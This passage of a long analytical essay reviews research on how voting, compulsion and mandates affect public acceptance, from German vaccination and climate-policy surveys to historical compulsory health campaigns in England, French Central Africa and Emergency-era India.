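Olken's own data show a similar ranking, although his findings seem to contradict these. When people were asked whether the project matched their wishes, having it in their own hamlet added 9.6 points, getting their favourite from the list added 8.2, and the plebiscite added 5.9. (The 8.2 may be too high, because people named their favourite after they knew which project had won.) The procedure can matter when the projects are similar, as Olken stresses, and still matter less than the outcome, as Esaiasson stresses.

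Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what researchers ask. *Process vs. Outcome* (Werner and Marien, 2020) reports twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In all twelve, people rated a participatory process as fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the result. But these ratings measured fairness, not acceptance, and among the Gothenburg travellers only about a third of a gain in perceived fairness carried over into acceptance. Olken's villagers also really voted, while most of the Swedes only read about voting, but that difference can't fully explain the disagreement because procedures had modest effects in the Swedish classrooms too.

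Studies of real referendums also find that both the outcome and the perceived fairness of the vote affect acceptance. In *Fair and Square*, Ajazaj and Rosenthal followed voters through four direct-democratic votes. Voters' judgements of fairness depended partly on whether they had won, but the part that did not depend on winning still made losing easier to accept.

### A correct prediction, imposed

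Suppose an authority, or an AI system advising it, perfectly predicts which option people would choose in a vote, and the authority imposes that option without holding one. The policy is the same as it would have been after a vote, and the same people like and dislike it. But because people did not choose it themselves, the authority may lose the extra satisfaction that Olken found and the extra cooperation that Dal Bó and colleagues found. Better forecasting would not help, because the forecast was already perfect.

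The figures from Gothenburg allow a rough comparison between choosing the popular option and holding a referendum. If 70% of people favour an option, choosing it over the alternative pleases 40 more people in every hundred. Getting the preferred outcome raises a person's acceptance by 40 points out of 100, so average acceptance rises by 16 points, while a referendum adds about 10. With a majority of only 55%, choosing the popular option adds 4 points and the referendum still adds 10. An accurate prediction of what people want therefore raises acceptance more than a vote does only when the majority exceeds about 62%. The exact threshold means little, because the calculation uses an experiment in which the procedure mattered more than usual and assumes that winners and losers respond to a referendum equally.

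An authority may get some of the benefit of a vote without holding one. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening to citizens and explaining a decision than by following majority opinion. The perfect forecaster only follows majority opinion. But citizens had to believe that the politicians had really paid attention, and those who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe it.

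The evidence supports this conclusion best for small groups making decisions with modest consequences. The students were playing for about $25 each, and Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result applies to states or nations. A person's vote has far more influence in a group of four than in a country. Olken compared a plebiscite with a meeting of local representatives, not with an order from an outsider. The students faced an enforceable fine whether or not they had voted for it, so their experiment does not measure control aversion, which is people's reluctance to do under compulsion what they would do freely.

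Holding a vote may do less to make a decision acceptable when the stakes are high. Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which the procedure made no difference once the issue was important to people. Remcho, in *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions*, describes a review of more than 20,000 articles and notes that researchers know far less about how people accept policies they oppose than about how they accept losing elections.

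Tanzania's villagization had much higher stakes than any of these experiments. If the people of Karagwe had voted for the hilltop sites where officials put them, they might have worked together more willingly once they arrived. But a family that lost its fertile valley fields would have had the same reason to object with or without a vote, and the farmers might well have voted to stay in the valley.

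## Why compulsion can lower willingness

People who are willing to do something may become less willing once they have to. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, asked Germans about keeping their living rooms at no more than 21°C. When the government only recommended this, 63% agreed with doing it, compared with 25% when the government enforced it. An official who correctly predicted the 63% and then passed a law would have misjudged how people would feel once they had no choice.

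### Reactance and other causes

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that when people feel that a freedom is threatened or lost, they have an unpleasant urge to restore it, which he called reactance. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes his theory in four steps. A person believes she is free to choose, something threatens that freedom, she feels reactance, and she tries to get the freedom back. The simplest way is to do the forbidden thing. If she can't, she may argue against the rule, think less of whoever made it, become aggressive or find the forbidden option more attractive. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes reactance as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts that strengthen each other.

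Whether a policy or a shortage provokes reactance depends on which option a person wanted to keep. In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) gave 973 Germans and then 1,394 Americans scenarios in which COVID-19 vaccination was compulsory or vaccine was scarce. The mandate mainly angered people who had not intended to get vaccinated, while the shortage mainly angered those who had. In another experiment, reported in *Vaccination policy reactance*, reactance averaged 3.44 under a mandatory policy and 2.54 under a voluntary one. People who supported mandates felt less reactance than others when vaccination was compulsory, but more when it was voluntary.

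Control aversion is economists' term for any drop in willingness caused by compulsion. Reactance is one cause, and Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, describe two more, in which a rule crowds out a motive people already had. A householder who turned down her heating for the sake of the climate may stop treating it as a moral question once the law decides it for her. She may also take the law as a sign that the government doubts people would do this willingly, or that it does not trust her.

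Willingness can also fall when nobody compels anyone. Some countries have changed their rules so that people count as organ donors after death unless they opt out. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* found that in countries that made this change, the number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 29% on average, while the number of donors after death rose by a statistically insignificant 7%. The fall seems to come partly from people thinking the new rule had already met the need for organs. A government could not prevent this kind of crowding out by making people feel freer.

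### A minimum that reduced effort

The best-known laboratory test of control aversion is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld 2006). One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up. The other player, the principal, receives two points for every point the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal can require a minimum or leave the choice free. The minimum is 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

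Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when they were free to choose. A purely selfish agent would instead give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when one was imposed, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one.

| Minimum the principal could require | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
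| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The minimum got more points from selfish agents, but it lost more from generous ones who had planned to give well above it. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice. The lowest minimum did the most damage because it offended people while forcing them to give very little. When the minimum was 20 points, the gain from selfish agents almost made up for the loss.

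The game is very different from a law, because the principal is one person who singles out another, while a legal limit on room temperature applies to everyone, including the minister who proposes it. This difference may matter, since the loss disappeared in a later version of the game when the minimum bound both players.

### Changing minds about vaccination

Researchers could study control aversion on a national scale in Germany because, for most of the pandemic, its government promised not to make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) surveyed the same 2,018 people three times, in April–May 2020, October–November 2020 and May 2021. Each time, respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they would agree with getting vaccinated if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary,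 and if it made vaccination mandatory and checked compliance. The researchers counted people who answered 0 or 1 as opposed, 2 as undecided, and 3 or 4 as willing.

| Share opposed | If voluntary | If mandated |
|---|---|---|
| In an average wave | 16.9% | 33.2% |
| In at least one wave | 34.6% | 52.4% |
| In all three waves | 3.3% | 16.5% |

Most opposition to voluntary vaccination was temporary. About a sixth of Germans were opposed in survey after survey, but fewer than a fifth of these opponents were the same people each time. Opposition to a mandate lasted longer. Of the 16.5% who consistently opposed compulsory vaccination, three-quarters had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. The researchers suggest that an early mandate could have turned passing doubts into lasting refusal.

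Careless answers could exaggerate how often people change their minds. To see how much, the researchers assumed that nobody's attitude had changed and that every apparent change came from people answering at random. About a third of the answers would have to be random to fit the data. The true share of consistent opponents would then be 5.9% for voluntary vaccination and 30.1% for a mandate, so the gap between the two policies would remain.

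### Where opinion would settle

The researchers also calculated how many people would end up opposed if respondents kept changing their minds at the same rate. They used a Markov process, a model in which a person's chance of moving to a new position depends only on her current one.

A simplified example with invented numbers has only two positions. Suppose that between one survey and the next, half of the opponents become willing and 5% of the willing become opposed. If 20 people in 100 are opposed at the start, 10 leave the group and 4 join it, which makes 14. In the next round 7 leave and about 4 join, which makes 11. The number stops changing when as many people join as leave. If x is the share opposed, that happens when:

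0.50x = 0.05(1 − x), so x = 0.05/0.55 ≈ 9%

This is called the stationary share, and it does not depend on how many people were opposed at the start. The real calculation works the same way but uses all five answers on the scale.

If opinions had kept changing at the rates seen between the first two waves, the share opposed would have settled at 18% for voluntary vaccination and 56.4% for a mandate. At the rates between the second and third waves, those shares would have been 10% and 24.9%. The researchers call this a thought experiment and not a prediction, because the rates kept changing. Still, the earlier figures show how unpopular a mandate might have been in the autumn of 2020. Between the first two waves, the share who fully agreed with compulsory vaccination for themselves dropped from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections rose about fifteenfold, while willingness to get vaccinated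 voluntarily hardly changed.

### Early and late mandates

By late July 2021, about 73% of German adults had received at least one dose. Schmelz and Bowles asked how a mandate would have changed the attitudes of the unvaccinated. They assumed that this group resembled the people in the May survey who were opposed to voluntary vaccination (13.7% of all adults) or undecided (13.3%). Of the 13.7% who were opposed, 9.8 points would have stayed opposed under a mandate, 1.1 would have become undecided and 2.8 would have become willing. About half of the undecided would have stayed undecided, and slightly more of the others would have become opposed than willing. The total opposed would therefore have barely changed.

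The researchers concluded that a late mandate would have reduced willingness much less than an early one, since most of the people it might have put off had already been vaccinated. This result follows partly from how they chose the group. People who already oppose voluntary vaccination cannot move from willing to opposed, so a mandate can do little to reduce willingness among them. The argument also assumes that people need vaccinating only once. If protection fades, the government needs the 73% to come back for another dose, and a mandate may put some of them off.

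An early mandate could also weaken people's influence on one another. In their 2021 paper, Schmelz and Bowles assume that people become more willing to get vaccinated as they see others do it, but less so when those others may have had no choice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without a mandate 40% of people would get vaccinated before seeing anyone else do it, and that every ten people vaccinated persuade six more. The total rises from 40% to 64%, then 78%, and eventually reaches everyone. Under a mandate, suppose that only 30% are willing at first and every ten persuade five. Willing vaccination then stops at 60%, and the government has to force the rest. In the paper's more pessimistic scenario, voluntary vaccination stalls too, and Schmelz and Bowles accept that enforcement is then unavoidable.

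### Ten policies compared

The 2026 paper extends the comparison to climate policy. In April 2022, 3,306 Germans answered questions about five measures: limiting room temperature, eating less meat, keeping cars out of city centres, giving up short flights and avoiding products with a large carbon footprint. Of them, 1,976 also answered questions about five COVID-19 measures: vaccination, masks, a contact-tracing app, and limits on meeting people and on travel.

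Schmelz and Bowles define a measure's cost of control as the average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the government enforces the measure instead of recommending it. The average cost of control was 52% larger for climate measures than for COVID-19 measures. For the room temperature limit, the share of respondents who chose 0 rose from 11% when it was recommended to 43% when it was enforced. The share who opposed enforced measures ranged from about a fifth for masks to about three-fifths for eating less meat.

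One possible reason for the difference is that people could see COVID-19 rules as a way to regain other freedoms, such as travel. A rule that keeps living rooms cooler is harder to present that way. The feeling that an enforced measure "restricts my freedom" was the best predictor of control aversion for all five climate measures, although only a minority felt this way about any of the ten measures. This feeling was least common for the measure on short flights, perhaps because Germans can take a train instead.

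In most cases, people's reaction to enforcement depended heavily on whether they believed the measure worked. Among people strongly convinced that masks and travel limits were effective, enforcement raised agreement, which makes sense if they worried that others would not do their part. But for limits on room temperature and meat, people who believed in the measure disliked enforcement about as much as people who did not, and neither concern about the climate nor trust in public institutions reduced that dislike. The researchers think people may defend decisions about their bodies and homes more from feeling than from calculation. They also suggest that respondents may have seen no good alternative to meat or to their existing heating.

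Objections to a mask mandate may fade once people learn that masks work. But a householder can accept everything an energy ministry says about heating and still object to the ministry deciding how warm her living room should be. This is a problem for an authority that justifies compulsion by what people would want if they were informed.

People who described themselves as more altruistic were more willing to adopt the measures voluntarily, but also more averse to control. A government that designs a rule to catch selfish people may therefore do the most damage to the motivation of people who were already cooperating, as the principals did in the laboratory.

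### How much enforcement it takes to break even

A mandate can still raise compliance if the government makes enough unwilling people comply. Let v be the share who would comply willingly if the measure were voluntary, m the share who would comply willingly under a mandate, and e the share of the unwilling whom enforcement reaches. Compliance under the mandate is then m + e(1 − m). To match voluntary compliance, it must equal v:

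m + e(1 − m) = v

e = (v − m)/(1 − m)

Taking agreement as a measure of willingness, the room temperature figures give:

e = (0.63 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.38/0.75 ≈ 0.51

Out of 100 households, 25 would comply willingly under the law and 75 would not. The government would need to make 38 of those 75, about half, comply just to match the 63 that would have complied if asked. Governments usually impose mandates because they want more than that. To reach 90 households, it would need to make 65 of the 75 comply, or 87%, and inspectors probably could not check that many living rooms. A rule against cars in city centres is much easier to enforce, because cameras can read number plates.

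In the autumn of 2020, about two-thirds of Germans were willing to be vaccinated if it was voluntary and 42% if it was compulsory. For a mandate to match voluntary uptake, enforcement would have had to reach about 43% of the unwilling. By the following July, 27 in every hundred adults had not had a dose. Assuming that none of them were willing under the voluntary policy and that about 6 would have become willing under a mandate, the mandate would have matched voluntary uptake without any enforcement.

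However, some people who agree with keeping a cooler living room will never turn the thermostat down, and the formula is sensitive to this gap between agreement and behaviour. If only half of the 63% did so voluntarily, while all of the 25% did so under the law, the break-even share would fall from 51% to about 9%. Many people who dislike a law also obey it without waiting for an inspector, and they count toward the share of unwilling people the government must get to comply. Both corrections favour the mandate. But the formula also counts a resentful household the same as a willing one, although the resentful household may vote against the next climate law.

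Schmelz and Bowles do not think governments should give up mandates, and they cite smoking and seat-belt rules as successes. They also describe how even a temporary ban on petrol cars in city centres could work. Electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them, because charging stations multiply and factories produce at larger scale. A ban might make some drivers less keen to buy an electric car for the climate's sake, but it would also make petrol cars less useful. If it pushed ownership past the point where most people would choose electric anyway, sales would keep rising after the government lifted it. If it put too many people off, sales would fall back once it ended. Their model has no estimated numbers, so it shows that a temporary ban could succeed but not how likely that is.

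### What people say they would do

All the German figures come from answers to hypothetical questions. The researchers report that answers about voluntary COVID-19 measures accurately predicted how many people later took up contact-tracing apps and vaccination. In May 2021, for example, 73% of respondents were willing to get vaccinated voluntarily or had already had two doses. By late July, 73% of adults had had at least one dose, and the rate of vaccination then dropped sharply. But nobody could check the answers about compulsory vaccination this way, because Germany had no general vaccination mandate.

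Those answers are also harder to interpret. The researchers wanted to know whether people would be "okay with" doing what the rule required, not whether they supported the rule or would obey it. A respondent who already keeps her living room at 20°C might still choose "not agree at all" under enforcement, because it is her only chance to object to the law. If many people answered like this, the cost of control partly reflects opposition to the policy and overstates the loss of willingness to do what the rule requires.

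American experiments that measured intentions got the opposite result. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies, the best of which used a nationally representative sample of 606 adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to imagine an employer who required vaccination against a new disease or one who preferred it but left the choice to the employee. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average intention to get vaccinated was 3.59 with the requirement and 3.36 without it. Even people prone to reactance had stronger intentions with the requirement (3.48) than without it (3.26).

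The two sets of results are compatible, because people can intend to comply with a rule they resent. In the same American experiment, people prone to reactance felt less moral and legal obligation to get vaccinated when the employer required it (2.98 against 3.29), although they were more likely to say they would do it. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* found a similar pattern in charitable donations. A nudge worked about as well on people who had refused to be nudged as on those who had agreed, but the refusers resented it more, by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For a single vaccination, the intention may be all a health ministry needs, and some actual mandates did raise uptake. But if the ministry will make other requests later, it also needs goodwill.

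### Beyond one German survey

Researchers have also found control aversion outside Germany, in laboratory experiments in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. To see whether upbringing mattered, Schmelz and Bowles compared older Germans raised under communism in the East with those raised in the West. The groups differed in their attitudes to vaccination, but in both, few people consistently opposed it when it was voluntary and many more did when it was compulsory. The comparison is useful, though both groups had by then lived in the same country for thirty years. These findings don't show that the 52% gap between climate and COVID-19 measures would appear elsewhere, or that it has lasted in Germany, where the survey took place just before the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

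Germany later introduced an actual heating rule, a 2023 law that in effect banned new gas heating systems, with exemptions and subsidies (Grist, republished by Mother Jones, 2026). Opponents named it the "heating hammer", and far-right parties used it against the government. In the same story, Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia Business School, said the government "basically fell" over it. That overstates the law's role, because the coalition broke up over the budget. The anger fits the survey's findings on heating, but heat pumps are also expensive to install, so the cost could have caused it as much as the compulsion did.

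In the story that Mother Jones republished, Bowles said that people do not feel controlled by a higher price, which suggests that governments could tax what they would otherwise ban. But some people do object to higher prices. In 2018, French drivers blocked roads over a fuel tax. Bowles's colleague Schmelz recommended offering better alternatives, which fits the result for short flights.

It is less clear whether governments can reduce control aversion by changing what people believe. In the survey, people who think a measure works usually mind enforcement less, but disliking enforcement may be what leads others to doubt the measure. A keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban has a motive to believe that it would do nothing for the climate. The researchers tested two messages, one explaining that enforcement stops other people from shirking and the other presenting emissions cuts as a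 shared moral duty. Neither made any real difference to agreement or to control aversion. A few lines in a questionnaire are a weak test of persuasion, but they were the researchers' only attempt to change anyone's mind in the climate survey.

The first message should have appealed to people who are willing to contribute as long as others do too. Such people may explain why some respondents, between 6% and 21% depending on the measure, agreed *more* with a measure when the government enforced it. This group is not visible in the average response. In a town where most residents share their view, perhaps because they have watched their neighbours ignore a voluntary limit on watering gardens in a drought, a mandate may raise willingness even though it would lower it nationally.

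## Compulsory health campaigns: uptake gained and trust lost

Germany never made COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone, so Schmelz and Bowles could only ask people how they would feel about a mandate. Other governments have compelled people to accept injections, examinations and operations. In those cases, researchers can compare how many people accepted treatment during a campaign with how much the same families trusted health workers afterwards.

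These campaigns are only partly cases of acting on people's informed wishes, because governments also meant most of them to benefit others. For example, *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* (1913), a column in the medical weekly *The Hospital*, justified compulsory smallpox vaccination as good for both the individual and the community.

### Smallpox vaccination in England

Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England in 1853 and tightened the law in 1867. *Origin of "Conscientious Objection" in Health Care* describes how the duty grew to cover all children up to 14, with fines for parents who refused.

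Leicester became a centre of resistance to compulsory vaccination. *Anti-vaccination movements in the world and in Brazil* quotes a local newspaper's account of a crowd that marched behind a banner to the police cells with a young mother and two men who had chosen prison over vaccinating their children. The crowd cheered them as they went in. In March 1885 the town held one of the most notorious anti-vaccination demonstrations in Europe. Local boards were supposed to prosecute parents who refused, but many gave up. According to the *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, an admiring account of an anti-vaccination campaigner, the law had stopped working in about 120 towns and districts before the government appointed a Royal Commission, which sat for seven years. That count comes from a partisan source, but the government is unlikely to have ordered such a long inquiry if refusal had been rare.

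Leicester still used the vaccine when smallpox appeared. In *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894), the physician James Grey Glover wrote that the town surrounded every case with revaccinated people. Its medical officer, inspectors and nurses had all been revaccinated, as had the others in the patient's house, whom officials also pressed to stay indoors. Glover remarked that there are other compulsions than those of law. People who would not vaccinate a healthy baby on Parliament's orders apparently accepted vaccination when smallpox was in the house, but they were under heavy pressure from neighbours and officials, so their acceptance was not entirely free.

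In 1898 Parliament gave way and let parents who did not believe vaccination was safe or effective apply for a certificate of conscientious objection. It thus excused parents whose refusal rested on what most doctors would have considered a factual mistake, without trying to work out what those parents would have wanted if they had not made it. Applicants still had to satisfy a magistrate in public. A bill of 1907 replaced the hearing with a declaration before a commissioner for oaths, costing 1s to 1s 6d. *The Hospital* attacked the bill in *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907). After the bill passed, a second article under the same title complained that it had in effect ended compulsion and that hardly anyone had noticed.

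Fear of smallpox could get people vaccinated faster than the law could. *Progress in State Medicine* (1903) reports that in 1900, when Glasgow had just over 400 cases, only 8,001 people over the age of ten were revaccinated, in a city of more than 750,000. The next year smallpox spread quickly and over 400,000 were revaccinated. The article cites these numbers in favour of compulsion, because the rush came too late for many. Between April 1900 and May 1902, 2,255 people who had refused caught the disease.

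Sweden had an equally strict law and much less trouble. From 1816, parents who failed to vaccinate a child under two faced a fine, or prison on bread and water if they couldn't pay. Lazuka and Jensen (2025), in *Multigenerational Effects of Smallpox Vaccination*, find that the law raised uptake only modestly. Uptake seems to have depended more on the number of vaccinators, who were mostly church assistants and musicians and were forbidden by the state to charge parents. It eventually settled at about 85%. The first known petition against vaccination appeared half a century after the vaccine arrived, and vaccinated Swedes were more likely to vaccinate their own children. But the authorities seldom fined anyone, and local officials avoided conflict with parents who objected on religious grounds. Sweden shows that people can live under a compulsory law without coming to distrust the vaccine,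 though they might have reacted differently if officials had prosecuted parents as Leicester's once did.

### COVID-19 certificates in Europe

In 2021 several European governments began to require a COVID-19 certificate, which showed that the holder had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative, for entry to places such as restaurants. A certificate rule lets people refuse the vaccine but makes refusal inconvenient. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes* estimates how many people would have had a first dose by the end of 2021 if three governments had not introduced the rule:

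| Country | First-dose uptake when announced | Uptake at end of 2021 | Estimate without certificates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

In France and Italy, the gain was larger among younger people. In Germany, the gain became statistically clear only at the end of November, when the government extended the rule to workplaces. These estimates depend on a model because nobody can observe what uptake would have been without certificates. Other researchers using different methods also found increases. Mills and Rüttenauer compared six countries that introduced certificates with weighted averages of similar countries that did not, and found higher uptake in several of the six. Karaivanov and colleagues estimated the German gain at 4.7 percentage points eleven weeks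 after the announcement. In the review *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to more vaccination or greater willingness to be vaccinated.

Certificates probably worked mainly on people who had been putting vaccination off. In an American survey covered by the review, the prospect of a certificate increased willingness to get vaccinated only among people who wanted a certificate. The German panel also suggests this, since most of the opposition to voluntary vaccination was temporary.

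Austria made COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022. The government suspended the law in March, before anyone had paid a fine, and parliament repealed it that summer. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* compares eight countries and associates Austria's mandate with a continuing fall in daily doses, by 332 per million people per day. It associates cash payments in Greece with an immediate rise of 1,197. The comparison does not account for changes in how many doses people needed, and by early 2022 most willing Austrians had already had theirs. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the mandate put people off, though it does suggest that an unenforced mandate persuades few of the people who are still unwilling.

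### American mandates and the next vaccine

Nine large American cities barred unvaccinated people from restaurants, gyms and theatres. Melo, Neilson and Kemboi, in *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, found no significant effect on vaccination, cases or deaths. They think city rules failed where national ones succeeded because people can easily eat in the next town. Mandates still caused problems in New York City, where 1,430 city workers were dismissed for refusing the vaccine and more than 90% of restaurants reported trouble with customers. Cohn and colleagues found that uptake in New York did rise, but they assessed the indoor rule together with cash incentives and employers' mandates. State mandates modestly raised uptake among health workers, who could not avoid the rule by spending an evening elsewhere.

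Even if a mandate succeeds with one vaccine, it can make people less willing to accept the next. Rains and Richards (2024) looked for this effect in the United States, where 19 states had mandates for groups such as state employees and 22 had banned vaccine requirements. The University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, CIDRAP, summarises their results in *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*. COVID-19 vaccination did not change significantly in the two months after a mandate began. But people in states with mandates got fewer boosters than people in states with bans, and both adults and children in the mandate states got fewer flu vaccinations. Rains and Richards concluded that mandates had reduced voluntary vaccination.

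*US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup*, a reply by the economist Jack Fitzgerald, shows that this result depends on Rains and Richards's choice to adjust for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate. With that adjustment, they were in effect comparing mandate states with ban states where the same share of people had been vaccinated. Suppose a mandate raises the vaccination rate by five percentage points. A mandate state at 70% would have reached only 65% without it, so its residents are less keen on vaccines than those of a ban state at 70%. We should therefore expect more flu jabs in the ban state, even if the mandate changed nobody's mind about flu. Statisticians call this distortion collider bias. Fitzgerald reran the models without the adjustment. A negative number in the table means lower uptake in mandate states.

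| Vaccine | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 booster | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Flu, adults | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Flu, children | −0.179 | +0.079 |

Fitzgerald argues that Rains and Richards had too little data to detect a small effect of mandates on COVID-19 vaccination, and that their finding of no effect does not prove the effect is zero. The finding is therefore weak support for the claim that the adjustment in the original models does no harm. Fitzgerald also does not claim that mandates raised flu vaccination. States that impose vaccine mandates differ in many ways from states that ban them, and neither column separates the effect of the mandate from those differences, so the American data leave open whether mandates reduced goodwill.

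If each vaccination counts equally, a two-point drop in uptake of each of the next seven vaccines would outweigh France's 13-point gain. Few surveys could trace such a small drop to a rule that ended years before.

Some of the reaction came from politicians. CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* reports that state legislators introduced 1,513 bills between 2019 and 2023 to weaken vaccine requirements or make vaccines harder to get. They passed 138. Republicans sponsored 86% of these bills. Legislators also passed 377 bills promoting vaccination in the same years. Because the count covers the whole pandemic, it doesn't show how much of the legislation was due to anger at mandates, anger at school closures or ordinary party competition.

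### Sleeping sickness in French Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams went from village to village in Cameroon and French Equatorial Africa (now Gabon, Chad, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic) looking for sleeping sickness, a fatal disease spread by tsetse flies. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) reports that the teams forced people, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that included spinal taps. In 1928 they examined 663,971 people in Cameroon alone. They treated many people, whether or not they were known to be infected, with atoxyl, an arsenic compound that blinded up to a fifth of patients and whose effective dose was close to its lethal one. Doctors outside the French colonies had stopped using atoxyl about a decade before the French did. The drug was very cheap, and the blindness it caused,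 unlike an abscess, did not usually appear on the day of the injection.

Later the teams injected whole villages with a drug called Lomidine, and had to repeat the injections every six months. The drug could cause gangrene and death, and doctors considered it too dangerous for Europeans. It also turned out not to prevent the disease. A French doctor who had taken part later called the injections "pointless" and "dangerous".

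The doctors in charge of the Lomidine injections tolerated harm to individual patients if it made others less likely to fall ill, and colonial governments also worried about losing workers. Nobody was acting on the villagers' informed wishes. Villagers who knew the facts about the drug would presumably have refused it, so those who resisted the injections were right.

Lowes and Montero digitised thirty years of reports from French military archives to work out how often the teams had visited each area. They compared these visits with household surveys from 1994 to 2014, adjusting for climate, disease, the slave trade, missions, education and wealth. Children under five had completed 53% of nine standard vaccines on average, but the share was 5.8 percentage points lower in areas the teams had visited in 15 of the 30 years than in areas with no visits. Adults in the visited areas were also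 5.4 percentage points more likely to refuse a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV.

Only 4.8% of all those surveyed refused the test, so a difference of 5.4 points is very large. The difference can exceed the average refusal rate because the typical respondent lived somewhere the teams had visited in about 12 of the 30 years. Taken literally, the estimates imply that almost nobody would refuse in an otherwise average area with no visits. Some people may refuse a blood test because they fear the result, but refusals also rose with past visits when the anaemia test is considered on its own, and fear of that result should be weaker.

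The teams did not choose villages at random. If they avoided hostile places, for example, the simple comparison would understate the damage. Lowes and Montero therefore looked for an *instrument*, something that affected how often the teams came but had no other influence on trust in medicine. They chose the soil's suitability for cassava relative to millet, a more traditional crop. People soak cassava in rivers and pools, where tsetse flies bite them. Cassava also yields about four times as many calories per acre as millet, so farmers clear less of the bush where the flies live. Areas suited to cassava therefore seemed to have more sleeping sickness, and the teams visited them more often.

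The estimates were larger when based only on the variation in visits that the soil predicts. Fifteen years of visits were then associated with a vaccination index 12.5 points lower and 8.2 points more refusals. The estimate for refusals is fairly solid, but the one for vaccination is less certain because its margin of error runs from a loss of about 27 points to a gain of 2.

Cassava might also affect health or trust in some other way, which can be checked in Cameroon. After the First World War, Britain took a strip of the country along the Nigerian border and ran no such campaigns there. Part of that strip rejoined Cameroon in 1961, so people on both sides of the old colonial border now live under the same government. Within 50 km of that border, places with soil better suited to cassava have fewer vaccinations and more refused tests on the formerly French side, but not on the formerly British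 side. If cassava itself made people wary of nurses, the pattern should appear on both sides. The difference between the two sides is clear for vaccination and weaker for refusals.

The distrust appears to be limited to medicine. In surveys from Cameroon and Gabon, people from heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police, the courts and parliament about as much as other people did. They were as likely as others to have a clinic nearby, but more likely to have had no contact with one in the past year. World Bank health projects received lower ratings in these areas, by roughly the difference between "moderately satisfactory" and "moderately unsatisfactory", while the Bank's other projects did no worse. The trust surveys were fairly small, so they could have missed a slight loss of trust outside medicine.

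Families seem to have passed the distrust on. The Eton people of central Cameroon have a song about the pain of the injections and the policemen who beat people who were slow to comply. In the 2004 Cameroon survey, refusals depended more on how often the teams had visited a person's own ethnic group than on how often they had visited the groups living around her, though Lowes and Montero cannot rule out that the two mattered equally.

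### Sterilisation under India's Emergency

India's government had promoted family planning since the 1950s, at first through clinics and later by paying people to be sterilised. In June 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. She jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay held no office but made sterilisation his cause. In April 1976, the government announced a population policy that allowed states to pass laws making sterilisation compulsory.

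No state law of that kind took effect, because officials had other means. *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, by the economist Pramod Kumar Sur (2021), describes how they gave public employees quotas of people to bring in for sterilisation. In June 1976 the state of Uttar Pradesh withheld pay from over 24,000 health and family planning staff who missed their quotas. Some citizens had to show a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation water or a ration card. One night that November, police surrounded the village of Uttawar, near Delhi, and used loudspeakers to order all males over 15 to the bus stop. They took away about 400 men, many on charges of possessing weapons or suspicion of planning violence, and sent them to clinics for sterilisation.

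About 8.3 million people were sterilised between April 1976 and March 1977, more than three times as many as the year before. Three-quarters were men, since a vasectomy is quick enough to perform in a temporary camp. In a survey of people sterilised in this period, 72% said government officials had influenced them and only 19% said they had acted on their own initiative. An official inquiry later received 1,778 complaints of deaths.

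The government wanted to slow population growth, which it expected to make the country richer. It was not trying to find out how many children each couple would want if well informed. Demand for sterilisation had probably been low even before the Emergency. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) cites earlier research showing that sterilisations rose when the government paid more or the harvest was poor, and that most of the men who accepted were poor and illiterate.

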